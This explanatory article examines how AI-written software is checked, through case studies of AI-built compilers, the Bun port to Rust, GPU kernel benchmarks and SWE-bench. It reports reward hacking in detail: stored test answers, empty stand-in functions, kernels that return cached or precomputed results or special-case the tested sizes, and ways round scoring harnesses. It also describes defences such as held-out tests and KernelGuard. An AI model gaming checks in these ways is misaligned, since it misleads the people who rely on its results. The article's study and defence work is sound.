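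Zhao and colleagues also had Codex write a compiler from scratch, with 46 tests that it could see, while a search program kept the versions that scored best. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored what they printed in a table of 2,900 lines. This version looked up each program it received and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program chose it over the real compiler.

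The same trick would have been much harder with CCC's tests, which included whole databases and an operating system. But adding tests doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents harder visible tests, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Testing a later AI-written compiler gave a result like Regehr's. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) used one small set of benchmarks to test Axon, a compiler Claude wrote under his supervision for a small programming language. Axon comes with proofs in Lean that its core translates correctly. The proofs don't cover the code that reads the source text or prints the assembly, and they rely on a description of the processor that might not match the real one.

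Rinard's tests ran short random sequences of instructions on a real processor and compared the results with that description. Of 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. An agent made five repairs, and the next 4,600 sequences all passed. One repair corrected how the description compared negative floating-point numbers. It had treated their bits as integers, which makes −2 larger than −1, so the proofs had been valid only for a processor that ordered negative numbers incorrectly.

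Another test printed random programs as text and read them back. All 13.8 million failed, apparently because nobody had tried the printer and the reader together. After four repairs, 18 million passed. The nine repairs cost less than $25.

As with CCC, a few small repairs fixed failures that had looked overwhelming, and Rinard takes this as evidence that the agent hadn't tailored Axon to its benchmarks. He also examined the code of all the repairs, which Regehr had declined to do, and found that they fixed general causes, not just the programs that had failed.

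## Bun: translating a program that already works

Porting a program means rewriting it in another language without changing what it does. This is the closest to compiling of all the jobs people give coding agents, since a compiler must also preserve the meaning of its source. Anyone unsure what the new program should do can run the old one and see, so nobody has to write a specification first. Carlini's agents could do the same with GCC, but they had to design their compiler themselves, whereas agents porting a program can translate its source code line by line.

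In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to port Bun, a program he created in 2021. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and runs its coding agent, Claude Code, on it, so Sumner was trying out his employer's newest model on software the company depends on.

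### Eleven days in May

Bun was written mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from mistakes in doing so. Some code released memory that was still in use, released it twice, or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code and adds most of the clean-up automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it, doing nothing else.

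Sumner asked for a literal translation and left tidying up for later. He spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One Claude instance translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 instances worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak.

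At first, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the translated code. When Sumner told the agents to get it to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, which met the request as he had worded it. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours the workarounds stopped.

The next step was to run the tests. They are written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so they run on either version of Bun. The suite has 60,624 tests on one Linux platform, which make 1,386,826 separate checks. Within two days of the first full run, the agents had reduced the number of test files with a failure from 972 to 23. Sumner required every test to pass on all six platforms before he merged the new code. He deleted and skipped none, and checked by hand that they were running. He merged just over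 a million lines on 14 May, 11 days after he started. The model use would have cost an ordinary customer about $165,000.

In addition to the tests, two agents reviewed every line before it went in, and Sumner read a lot of the Rust next to the Zig himself. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. In *The Pulse*, Gergely lists an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite among the requirements for repeating the project.

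### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Here is one of them, simplified:

```
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

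The function in the middle adds a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it, and returns the file's position in that list. The line around it checks that the position is the expected one.

Programmers usually make a debug build of a program, which contains extra checks for their own use, and a release build, which leaves out some of these checks so that it runs faster for users. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program runs the code inside the brackets before calling it, and this puts the file on the list in both builds. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds together with everything inside the brackets, so the file never went on the list in those builds. Live updates then failed in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages.

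Debug builds worked correctly, so a programmer who tried the feature in one would have seen nothing wrong. The repair is easy once someone has found the fault, because a call on its own line above the check stays in every build:

```
let index = insert_stale(file);
debug_assert!(index == expected);
```

Another regression involved text that uses two bytes per character. If a damaged file has a two-byte marker followed by five more bytes, those five bytes make two characters with one byte left over. Bun's Zig code ignored the spare byte and read the rest, but the Rust function that replaced it crashed the whole program.

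In a third case, Bun printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. Bun marks colours in its messages with codes such as `<r>`. The Zig compiler converted these codes before the program filled in the package name, while the Rust code filled in the name first and then searched the whole message for codes. The name was a clickable link that ended in a backslash and was followed by `<r>`, so the Rust code misread the two together and printed a stray "r".

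A fourth bug came from a placeholder value, not from similar-looking code. An agent had written 64 where the Zig code used 2,048 and left a comment that the proper value would be put in later. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. Bun's tests had evidently never come near the limit.

### When nobody knows what the old program was meant to do

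A C function from Trail of Bits shows the same problem on a small scale. It adds one to a number, and three models translated it into Python as `n + 1`. Tests on 5, 100 or a million would pass. But on most computers the largest C `int` is 2,147,483,647. Adding one to that gives 2,147,483,648 in Python, while a compiled C program will often wrap round to −2,147,483,648.

Which translation is right depends on the author's intentions, and Trail of Bits suggests two. The author may have known that `n` would never get that large, in which case the Python is fine. Or the author may have looked at the compiled program, seen that it wrapped round, and relied on this elsewhere. A cautious translator could copy the wrapping:

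```
def increment(n):
    return (n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31
```

This gives 6 for 5 and −2,147,483,648 for the largest C `int`. But if the function counts visitors to a website, the simple version is better, because a visitor count should not be negative.

A team with the old program can run it on the largest number and see what it does, at least with that compiler. They then know what behaviour to preserve, but someone still has to decide whether to preserve it. This question came up with one of Bun's own tests, which gave Bun a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of a kind of working memory called the stack. The Rust version used less stack and read the file successfully, which was an improvement but made the test fail.

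### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner's post the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). Kelley asks how a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop". Kelley, who had long been unhappy with the quality of Bun's code, also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version around the clock. But Kelley admits to having doubted that the technology could manage such a port, and acknowledges that Sumner did it.

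One reply is that the tests for a port only have to show that Bun behaves as it did before, not that it has no bugs. If the old version leaked memory in some rare case and the new one does too, the port has made nothing worse. A test suite could therefore miss hundreds of old bugs and still be good enough to check a translation.

Both versions pass the same tests, but that shows unchanged behaviour only in the cases the tests cover. The old bugs had survived outside those cases, and new ones can too, as all 19 regressions did. People also tend to write tests for mistakes they have made or can imagine making. In Zig, the contents of an `assert` stay in release builds, so nobody working in Zig had a reason to test whether they disappear.

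Kelley's objection leaves out everything except the tests. The agents translated existing code, so most of Bun's behaviour carried over with its structure, including behaviour no test covers. "Unreviewed" is also too strong for code that two agents had checked line by line and Sumner had read in part. One of the faults the reviewing agents caught was in code that closes a connection to another program. Bun passes a block of memory to a C library, which finishes with it a moment later. Zig would have left the memory alone, but Rust released it as soon as the function ended, so the library would have used memory that had already been released, then released it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but the reviewer found the fault by reading it.

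Rust's compiler also checks for the kinds of memory mistake that had caused problems in Bun. It checks every path through ordinary Rust code, including paths that the tests miss. It can't do this inside blocks that programmers mark as `unsafe`, which Bun needs to work with C and C++ libraries. In July, these blocks made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

The 19 regressions prove Kelley right that passing the suite was not enough to show that the port was correct. But that is only about one regression for every 28,000 lines of Zig, which suggests that the port was a good one. By July, though, only users of Claude Code and people willing to try an unfinished version had had a chance to find regressions.

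After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript and CSS. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. This kind of fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it can detect wrong output only when there is something to compare it with, such as output from the old version of Bun.

### From the merge to Bun 1.4

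Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux, but Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms the switch. Heavy use of Claude Code is good evidence that the parts of Bun it needs work, but much weaker evidence that the rest does.

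Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications, tested the Rust version of Bun on problems it had with the old version. A script that repeatedly read the same stored file used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds on the old version, and its memory use kept growing until the system stopped it. On the Rust version, the script ran for 4,096 rounds and peaked at about 118 megabytes. The old version also left a pool of database connections permanently stuck after the system paused and resumed an application, while the Rust version recovered. Bun's own tests had caught neither problem. Prisma launched its service on the Rust version but said people still needed to review the translated code.

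The public release took longer. On 24 June Sumner promised Bun 1.4 for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists the missed release dates in between and calls the wait the longest between stable releases since 2022. Critics also pointed to the number of open pull requests (proposed changes not yet accepted or rejected). Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August Piirainen found more than 5,000 open in total.

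These figures are weak evidence of the port's quality. An agent that proposes changes faster than anyone can deal with them will create a backlog even if the existing code is excellent, and a proposal may add a feature or fix a bug that dates from the Zig version. The figures do show that checking and accepting changes had become the slow part of the work. Lockwood is also right that the $165,000 excludes the cost of the computers that run Bun's tests and everything the team spent after the merge.

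The release also included much more than the port. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, report fixes for more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3 and over 1,500 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program Bun aims to replace. They had also rewritten two of the main networking modules and added, among many other things, a library for editing images. All of this work could delay a release and introduce new bugs.

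Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with 202 fixes. Bun's release notes describe more than a dozen of the faults as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a command for deleting a folder and its contents failed with an error. The notes don't separate faults in the translation from faults in the work that came after it. Bun's code is public, so anyone could check a particular case by running the failing program on both the last Zig version and the version that Sumner merged on 14 May. If it fails only on the merged version, the port is the likely cause.

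The origins of a few faults are already clear. The port introduced the `debug_assert!` fault and the limit on file names. The limit also exposed an old bug in the Zig code, which went one place past the end of a list when the list filled up. On Linux and Macs, the Zig version would have written into memory it shouldn't touch, while the Rust version stopped with an error. Version 1.4.2, released a day after 1.4.1, fixed a fault that gave two variables the same name and stopped some programs from loading. Bun traces that fault to 1.4.1, which came almost four months after the port.

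GitHub made it easier to tell such faults apart by porting in stages. It moved its Copilot runtime, the software that runs its coding agent, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team split the port into 128 pull requests and kept releasing new versions throughout, so if something broke, the cause was probably in a recent pull request. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite this size before coding agents. Toub led the work and colleagues reviewed it, but as Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), no human read all the lines. The pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each.

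### Comparing every byte

A smaller port from early 2026 used the old program far more strictly. LibJS is the part of the Ladybird web browser that runs JavaScript. Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and Codex to port its first half from C++ to Rust. This half contains a parser, which turns a program's text into a tree, and a compiler, which turns the tree into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of LibJS carries out.

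*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks of small, closely directed steps. Both versions gave identical output on 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script on every page. Ladybird (2026) reported at the end of February that the Rust version had become the default on all platforms.

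Comparing bytecode finds mistakes that comparing results would miss. Suppose a web page contains this line:

```
if (year === 2100) { showWarning(); }
```

Anyone who opens the page in 2026 will see no warning, whether or not LibJS translated `showWarning()` correctly. But the compiler has already produced bytecode for the warning, so a mistake in that bytecode shows up as a difference the first time anyone loads the page. Kling could therefore use any website as a test case without writing a test or knowing the right answer.

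The requirement is stricter than necessary, since two correct compilers can produce different code for the same program. Kling had the Rust code copy even the C++ code's choice of where to keep values, and accepted that the result reads like translated C++ until someone tidies it. But nobody had to decide whether a difference mattered, because any difference counted as a fault. The method also preserves the old version's bugs, and a script that Kling never loaded could still expose a difference.

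Much of Bun could not pass such a test, because what a web server does depends on the timing of requests, and because Sumner wanted the new version to handle memory differently. But some parts of Bun turn text into text, and for a later port the team compared the output directly. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced `bun check`, a port of Microsoft's program for finding type errors in TypeScript, such as text where a function expects a number. It passes all 51,210 of Microsoft's conformance tests. Sumner writes that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex, so the team took 72 popular open-source projects and deliberately broke their settings, for instance by leaving out packages they needed. Then they ran both programs on each project and required every error to match, including its line, column and error code.

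## GPU kernels: when the generator searches for whatever the test rewards

Sumner's agents had to make the new Bun behave like the old one, and they could stop once it did. An agent that writes GPU kernels has no such stopping point, because a kernel has to be both correct and as fast as possible.

A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of small calculations at once, and companies train and run AI models on large numbers of them. A GPU kernel is a short program for one step of that work, such as multiplying two matrices. It is unrelated to the kernels of Linux or Lean. Few people can write fast GPU kernels, and even a small speed-up matters to a company that runs the same kernel all day on thousands of GPUs.

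AI systems that search for fast GPU kernels using only tests have often produced kernels that score well and are useless. Tests look ideal for judging kernels because both correctness and speed can be measured. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, can already do most of the calculations, only more slowly, so it provides the right answer for any input, and a clock measures the speed. An AI system can write thousands of versions and keep the fastest one that agrees with PyTorch, without anyone reading the code.

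### Gaps in the usual check

KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford University, became the standard test of AI-written kernels. It runs the kernel and PyTorch on a few random inputs, compares the two outputs, and times the kernel.

Each task used inputs of a single size, so a kernel that worked only for that size could pass. In some tasks, the output was the same whatever the input. One example is the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The average of four such shares is always 1/4, so a kernel can return 0.25 without reading its input. This kernel is always correct and enormously faster, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a faster softmax.

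The comparison needs a tolerance because a fast kernel may add numbers in a different order and so round differently. If the check accepts errors of up to 0.01 and all the correct answers lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, removed 43 KernelBench tasks for faults such as these.

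Timing measurements can also mislead. The computer's main processor sends a job to the GPU and continues without waiting, so if the clock stops before the GPU has finished, a slow kernel looks fast. Some KernelBench tasks took only about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the clock mostly measured how long the kernel took to start. If a timing loop repeats the same input, a kernel can store its first answer and return it every time. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, which kernels could get by returning stored answers while still passing the correctness checks.

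### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models translated PyTorch operations into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and a search program kept the best kernels and combined them into new versions. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports Sakana's claim that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The speedups for whole neural networks were much smaller, such as 1.24 times for one that recognises images. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused PyTorch's answers.

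Sakana published more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could try them, and a reader who posts as main_horse did. Some of the kernels had skipped the correctness check through a flaw in how the test program used memory. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked main_horse and added that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised and promised to revise its paper.

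The revision came out that September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they left out the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited these loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch.

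Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and times it in more than one way. Kernels in these tests ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, still a good return on about $5 of model use per kernel. But the search had measured speed at only one input size, and some of the simpler kernels lost their advantage at other sizes.

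### Why searching changes what a pass means

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the kernels a model writes is good, and 1 in 1,000 is bad but passes because of a gap in the test.

| Kernels tried | Good ones expected | Bad ones expected to pass | Chance that at least one bad one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | almost certain |

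Ten of every eleven kernels that pass are bad. If the model searches for longer, more kernels pass, but the proportion of bad ones stays the same.

Keeping only the fastest kernel makes the problem worse. A kernel that skips the calculation will usually look faster than any correct one, as Sakana's did, so only one has to pass the test for a bad kernel to be selected. If about one kernel in 1,000 is bad and passes, the chance of selecting a bad one is about 10% with 100 kernels, and it is nearly certain with 10,000.

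A better test helps. If a further check catches 99 of every 100 bad kernels, a million attempts yield 100 good ones and only 10 bad ones. A better model helps too, provided it doesn't also get better at finding gaps in the test. The table understates the problem by treating every attempt as independent. A real search builds on its best kernel so far, and once that kernel exploits a loophole, later versions inherit it.

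This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If an engineer wrote a kernel to do the calculation, passing KernelBench is fair evidence that it works, since few such kernels pass without doing the calculation correctly. But a search for any kernel that passes will also find kernels that pass without doing the calculation correctly.

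An ordinary compiler never sees its user's tests, but a search program learns something from the test in every round. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a formula for how much extra testing this requires. Suppose the test scores a kernel from 0 to 1 on each of N randomly chosen configurations, meaning input sizes and other settings, and takes the average. Suppose also that the generator has received k bits of feedback, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the kernel's true average is no more than r below the measured one, where

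**r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).**

Each yes-or-no answer can double the number of kernels the search might go on to produce, and the measured score has to be about right for all of them at once. For r = 0.1 and 95% confidence, a program written without feedback needs about 185 configurations. A search with ten rounds of feedback, each showing only whether the new kernel beat the best so far, needs about 530. With the detailed timings the models received in Gallego's experiments, it needs about 67,000. The formula covers the worst case, so a particular search may need far fewer, but the example in the paper had only three configurations.

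Developers also train some models on such tests, rewarding kernels that are correct and fast. *Dr. Kernel*, an ICML 2026 paper, warns that models may learn to cheat for those rewards.

### What researchers found in 2026

Gallego had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write Apple GPU kernels for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received its last kernel's score and wrote a new kernel, which replaced the best so far if it scored higher. Gallego then ran the final kernel on a configuration held out from the search.

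Fifty-three of the final kernels had become at least 5% faster than the starting version, and 16 of them (30%) failed to carry this gain over. One of the 16, by Opus, worked like this:

```
if (d == 2) { fast method }
else        { slow method }
```

The kernel was about eight times as fast as the starting version on the configurations used in the search, which all had `d` equal to 2. On the held-out configuration, where `d` was 3, it was 10% slower. The instructions had forbidden models from hard-coding such values, but the kernel didn't break that rule, because it read `d` at run time and then selected a method.

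Nobody had asked the models to cheat, and engineers often write special code for common cases. GPT-5.5 explained one of its shortcuts by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". Opus's kernel would be excellent if users only needed `d` equal to 2, but it failed because the specification required it to handle other values too.

In nine of the 16 failures, the code was tuned for the tested settings and not for others. Three used a method that suited only the kind of data or sizes in the search. Two gave wrong answers, including a Gemini kernel that had seemed 36 times as fast. The remaining two were real improvements, but the held-out configuration already ran at the hardware's limit, so they could not make it faster. Without those two, the failure rate is 26%. Each model had only one run per task, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 40%.

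Zhao and colleagues, who tested Claude's C compiler, had earlier reported a much higher figure in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps on each of 43 KernelBench tasks, seeing only how fast the kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured whether training got faster. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel had sped up but training had not.

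Zhao and colleagues count all of these as reward hacking, which is too broad. If an operation takes 1% of the training time, doubling the kernel's speed saves half a percent, and a tiny delay elsewhere can cancel that out. The growing gap between success on the visible measure and success in training is more informative. It rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, as longer searches mostly found improvements that existed only in the test.

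Cheating also occurs in open competitions. *KernelBot* describes a platform where anyone can compete to write the fastest GPU code, and many competitors now use agents. At ICML 2026, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues reported on three of its contests in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. Before they added their defence system, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. Competitors may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, and the counts include only the hacks that somebody recognised. Gallego looked only at winners, whereas these rates cover all submissions, so a hacked entry could still rank first in a contest even at the lower rate.

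### Better tests and their limits

KernelGuard combines rules written by experts, a check for physically impossible speeds, and an AI judge that looks for cheating. When the judge flags a new trick with high confidence, the system adds an automatic rule for it that takes little compute to run.

Testing on held-out configurations catches kernels that work only for the settings already tested. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* describes a tool that makes this check routine. The tool runs the original and optimised kernels on the same new input sizes, so testers don't blame the optimised version for a failure the original shares.

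The new settings have to be secret and hard to guess. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and on each of these tasks at least one model wrote a special branch for that configuration. On one of them, GPT-5.5's kernel ran 2.31 times as fast as the starting version in the held-out test. After Gallego removed the hint and repeated the search, the new kernel ran at 0.68 times the starting speed. A model can still guess a secret value if it is a standard one, such as a common length in cryptography. Two of the size tests worked because the models had prepared for powers of two and the held-out sizes were 192 and 1,536.

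A held-out test also has to measure speed. All nine of Gallego's neglected-setting kernels gave correct answers on the new configuration, but eight ran slower there than the starting version. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) found in *CUDA Beaver* that models repairing broken kernels often got them to pass by replacing the fast code with simple, slow code. Requiring the repaired kernel to keep more of its speed changed some success rates by up to 40 percentage points.

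The GPU is also part of the configuration. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 18% of correct AI-written kernels were slower than PyTorch on an A100, and 76% were slower on an L20.

Testers can also compare a kernel's speed with what the hardware could do at best. Stanford's example is the multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes 2 × 4,096³ additions and multiplications, or about 137 billion. NVIDIA's H100 does at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the job needs about 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the numbers in and out of memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but that can happen at the same time. If a kernel reports 0.05 milliseconds, it almost certainly hasn't done the work. (The count assumes the ordinary method, and Strassen's would lower it a little.)

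This check catches only extreme claims. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on 30 operations from real workloads, and the agents' kernels reached at most about 10% of the hardware's limit. At that level, the matrix job would take 1.4 milliseconds. A fake kernel with a reported time of 0.2 milliseconds would look seven times as fast and still pass the check.

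Some kernels exploit the scoring process. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a kernel written by OpenAI's o3 that found the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned it. To prevent such exploits, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) run each kernel in a separate process, fix the GPU's clock rate and clear its fast memory in *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel tasks. They still flagged 14.5% of their own agent's submissions for reward hacking. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, also keeps the timing under the evaluator's control. Isolation makes the test harder to tamper with, but it doesn't catch a kernel that runs fairly and performs well only at the tested sizes.

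Even with all its automatic checks, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends reading the code of any kernel that scores highly. This is far less work than reviewing everything an agent writes, because a search may try thousands of kernels and keep one. A reader, or even a text search for conditions such as `d == 2`, would find most of the special cases in Gallego's study.

Some faults are very hard to spot by reading the code, though. One of Opus's kernels had no special branch, but one of its routines, which was fast in the tested mode, used up the GPU's fastest storage in another mode and slowed the kernel there to a third of its starting speed. The Gemini kernel that gave wrong answers had a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. Running these kernels on new configurations exposed both faults.

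The developers in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* don't review the kernel code. When they saw 1,000-fold speed-ups, they banned stored answers and similar shortcuts, then continued. Speed-ups that large are hard to miss, but a false gain of 30% would have looked like a success.

Asking agents to check their own work for cheating has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues had agents review their progress after every improvement, the cheating rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm puzzles.

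AI judges do better on clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found that a judge caught unambiguous cheating very well and that held-out tests added little. But judges also raise false alarms. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a personal blog post, describes a METR challenge in which Claude checked kernels for cheating. The blogger changed a standard setting that helps a GPU calculate while it waits for memory. The kernel gave the right answers and Claude called it legitimate in its review, but the system rejected it for reward hacking. The kernel was also slightly slower than the blogger's earlier version, which makes cheating unlikely.

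### Newer models and agents

Stronger models seem to cheat less, but they still cheat. On the larger programming tasks that Zhao and colleagues used for Claude's C compiler, stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden test scores, but every model had one. Gallego's three models, all newer than those in the workshop study, still tailored their kernels to the test.

The software around a model also affects how often it reward hacks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days while the underlying language model stayed fixed. They kept a new version only if it did better on scores hidden from the agent. None of the tasks used for this selection involved kernels, yet the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell from 55% to 32%. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had developed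 over two years. Selecting on hidden scores probably favoured agents whose improvements were real.

By November 2026, kernel-writing systems usually had some defence against cheating. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists the defences used in current systems. ForgeKernel, for example, rejects kernels that hand the work back to the reference program. A system from Cursor and NVIDIA ran for about three weeks on 27 GPUs, and its developers report that they did not step in while it debugged, tested and optimised its kernels. The only defence listed for it is the benchmark's rule against results that beat the hardware's limit.

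## Bug fixes that pass the tests and are still rejected

Gallego's models saw a score after every round and could optimize for it. SWE-bench, the best-known test of how well AI repairs software, hides its tests from the model, which leaves much less room for reward hacking. Even so, when the software's maintainers read AI fixes that had passed, they rejected more than half.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

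Open-source projects keep public lists of issues, which are mostly bug reports. When someone submits a fix in a pull request, a project maintainer reads it and either merges it or asks for changes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that people had already resolved with merged pull requests in 12 Python projects. A model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. A script then runs tests that failed on the old code because of the bug, along with regression tests that already passed. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

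One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django's `authenticate` function checks a visitor's login, and it used to search the database even when the visitor had given no username. Here is the function with the human fix, simplified:

```
def authenticate(username, password, other):
    if username is None:
        username = other.get("email")
    if username is None or password is None:   # the fix
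        return None                            # the fix
    ...                                        # look up the user
```

The lines about email are for sites where people log in with an email address. A test for the bug can call the function with no username and check that it makes no database queries. A regression test can check that an ordinary user can still log in.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes GPT-5.2's attempt to reproduce this fix from memory. OpenAI describes the result as the exact human fix, but GPT-5.2 called its version approximate and put the two new lines at the top of the function, above the lines that handle email. On a site where people log in by email, `username` is still empty at that point, so the function returns early and nobody can log in. This version would pass the test for the bug because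 it makes no needless search. A regression test would catch the mistake only if it logged somebody in by email.

Researchers saw fixes like this long before language models could program. GenProg, a repair tool from around 2010, deleted, copied and swapped statements in a C program until the program passed its tests. Its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues, including Martin Rinard, who later supervised Axon, examined the patches and found correct ones for only two bugs. Most of the patches gave wrong output even on the tests' own inputs, because some of the test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. The great majority amounted to deleting functionality, which stops a crash by removing the feature that crashes. The researchers then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least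 as many correct patches as GenProg.

### Tests that reject right fixes

By early 2026 the best models were passing about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, after re-examining 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

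That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail of the human fix that a correct fix did not need. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show more information in its diagrams. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. If a model solves the problem using a different function name, the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

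In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task's issue reported a bug in SymPy, an algebra library. Its function for solving equations such as x⁵ = 289 using only remainders after division by 17 missed the solution x = 0, which works because 289 is 17 × 17 and so has remainder 0. The human pull request fixed this bug and two others in the same function. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

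Faults like these make a benchmark unfair, but they don't cause it to accept bad fixes, so the 59.4% figure isn't evidence that the fixes that pass are bad.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced it in version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The models had seen some of the answers, though not the tests, so a pass was weaker evidence of how they would do on a bug that nobody had fixed yet.

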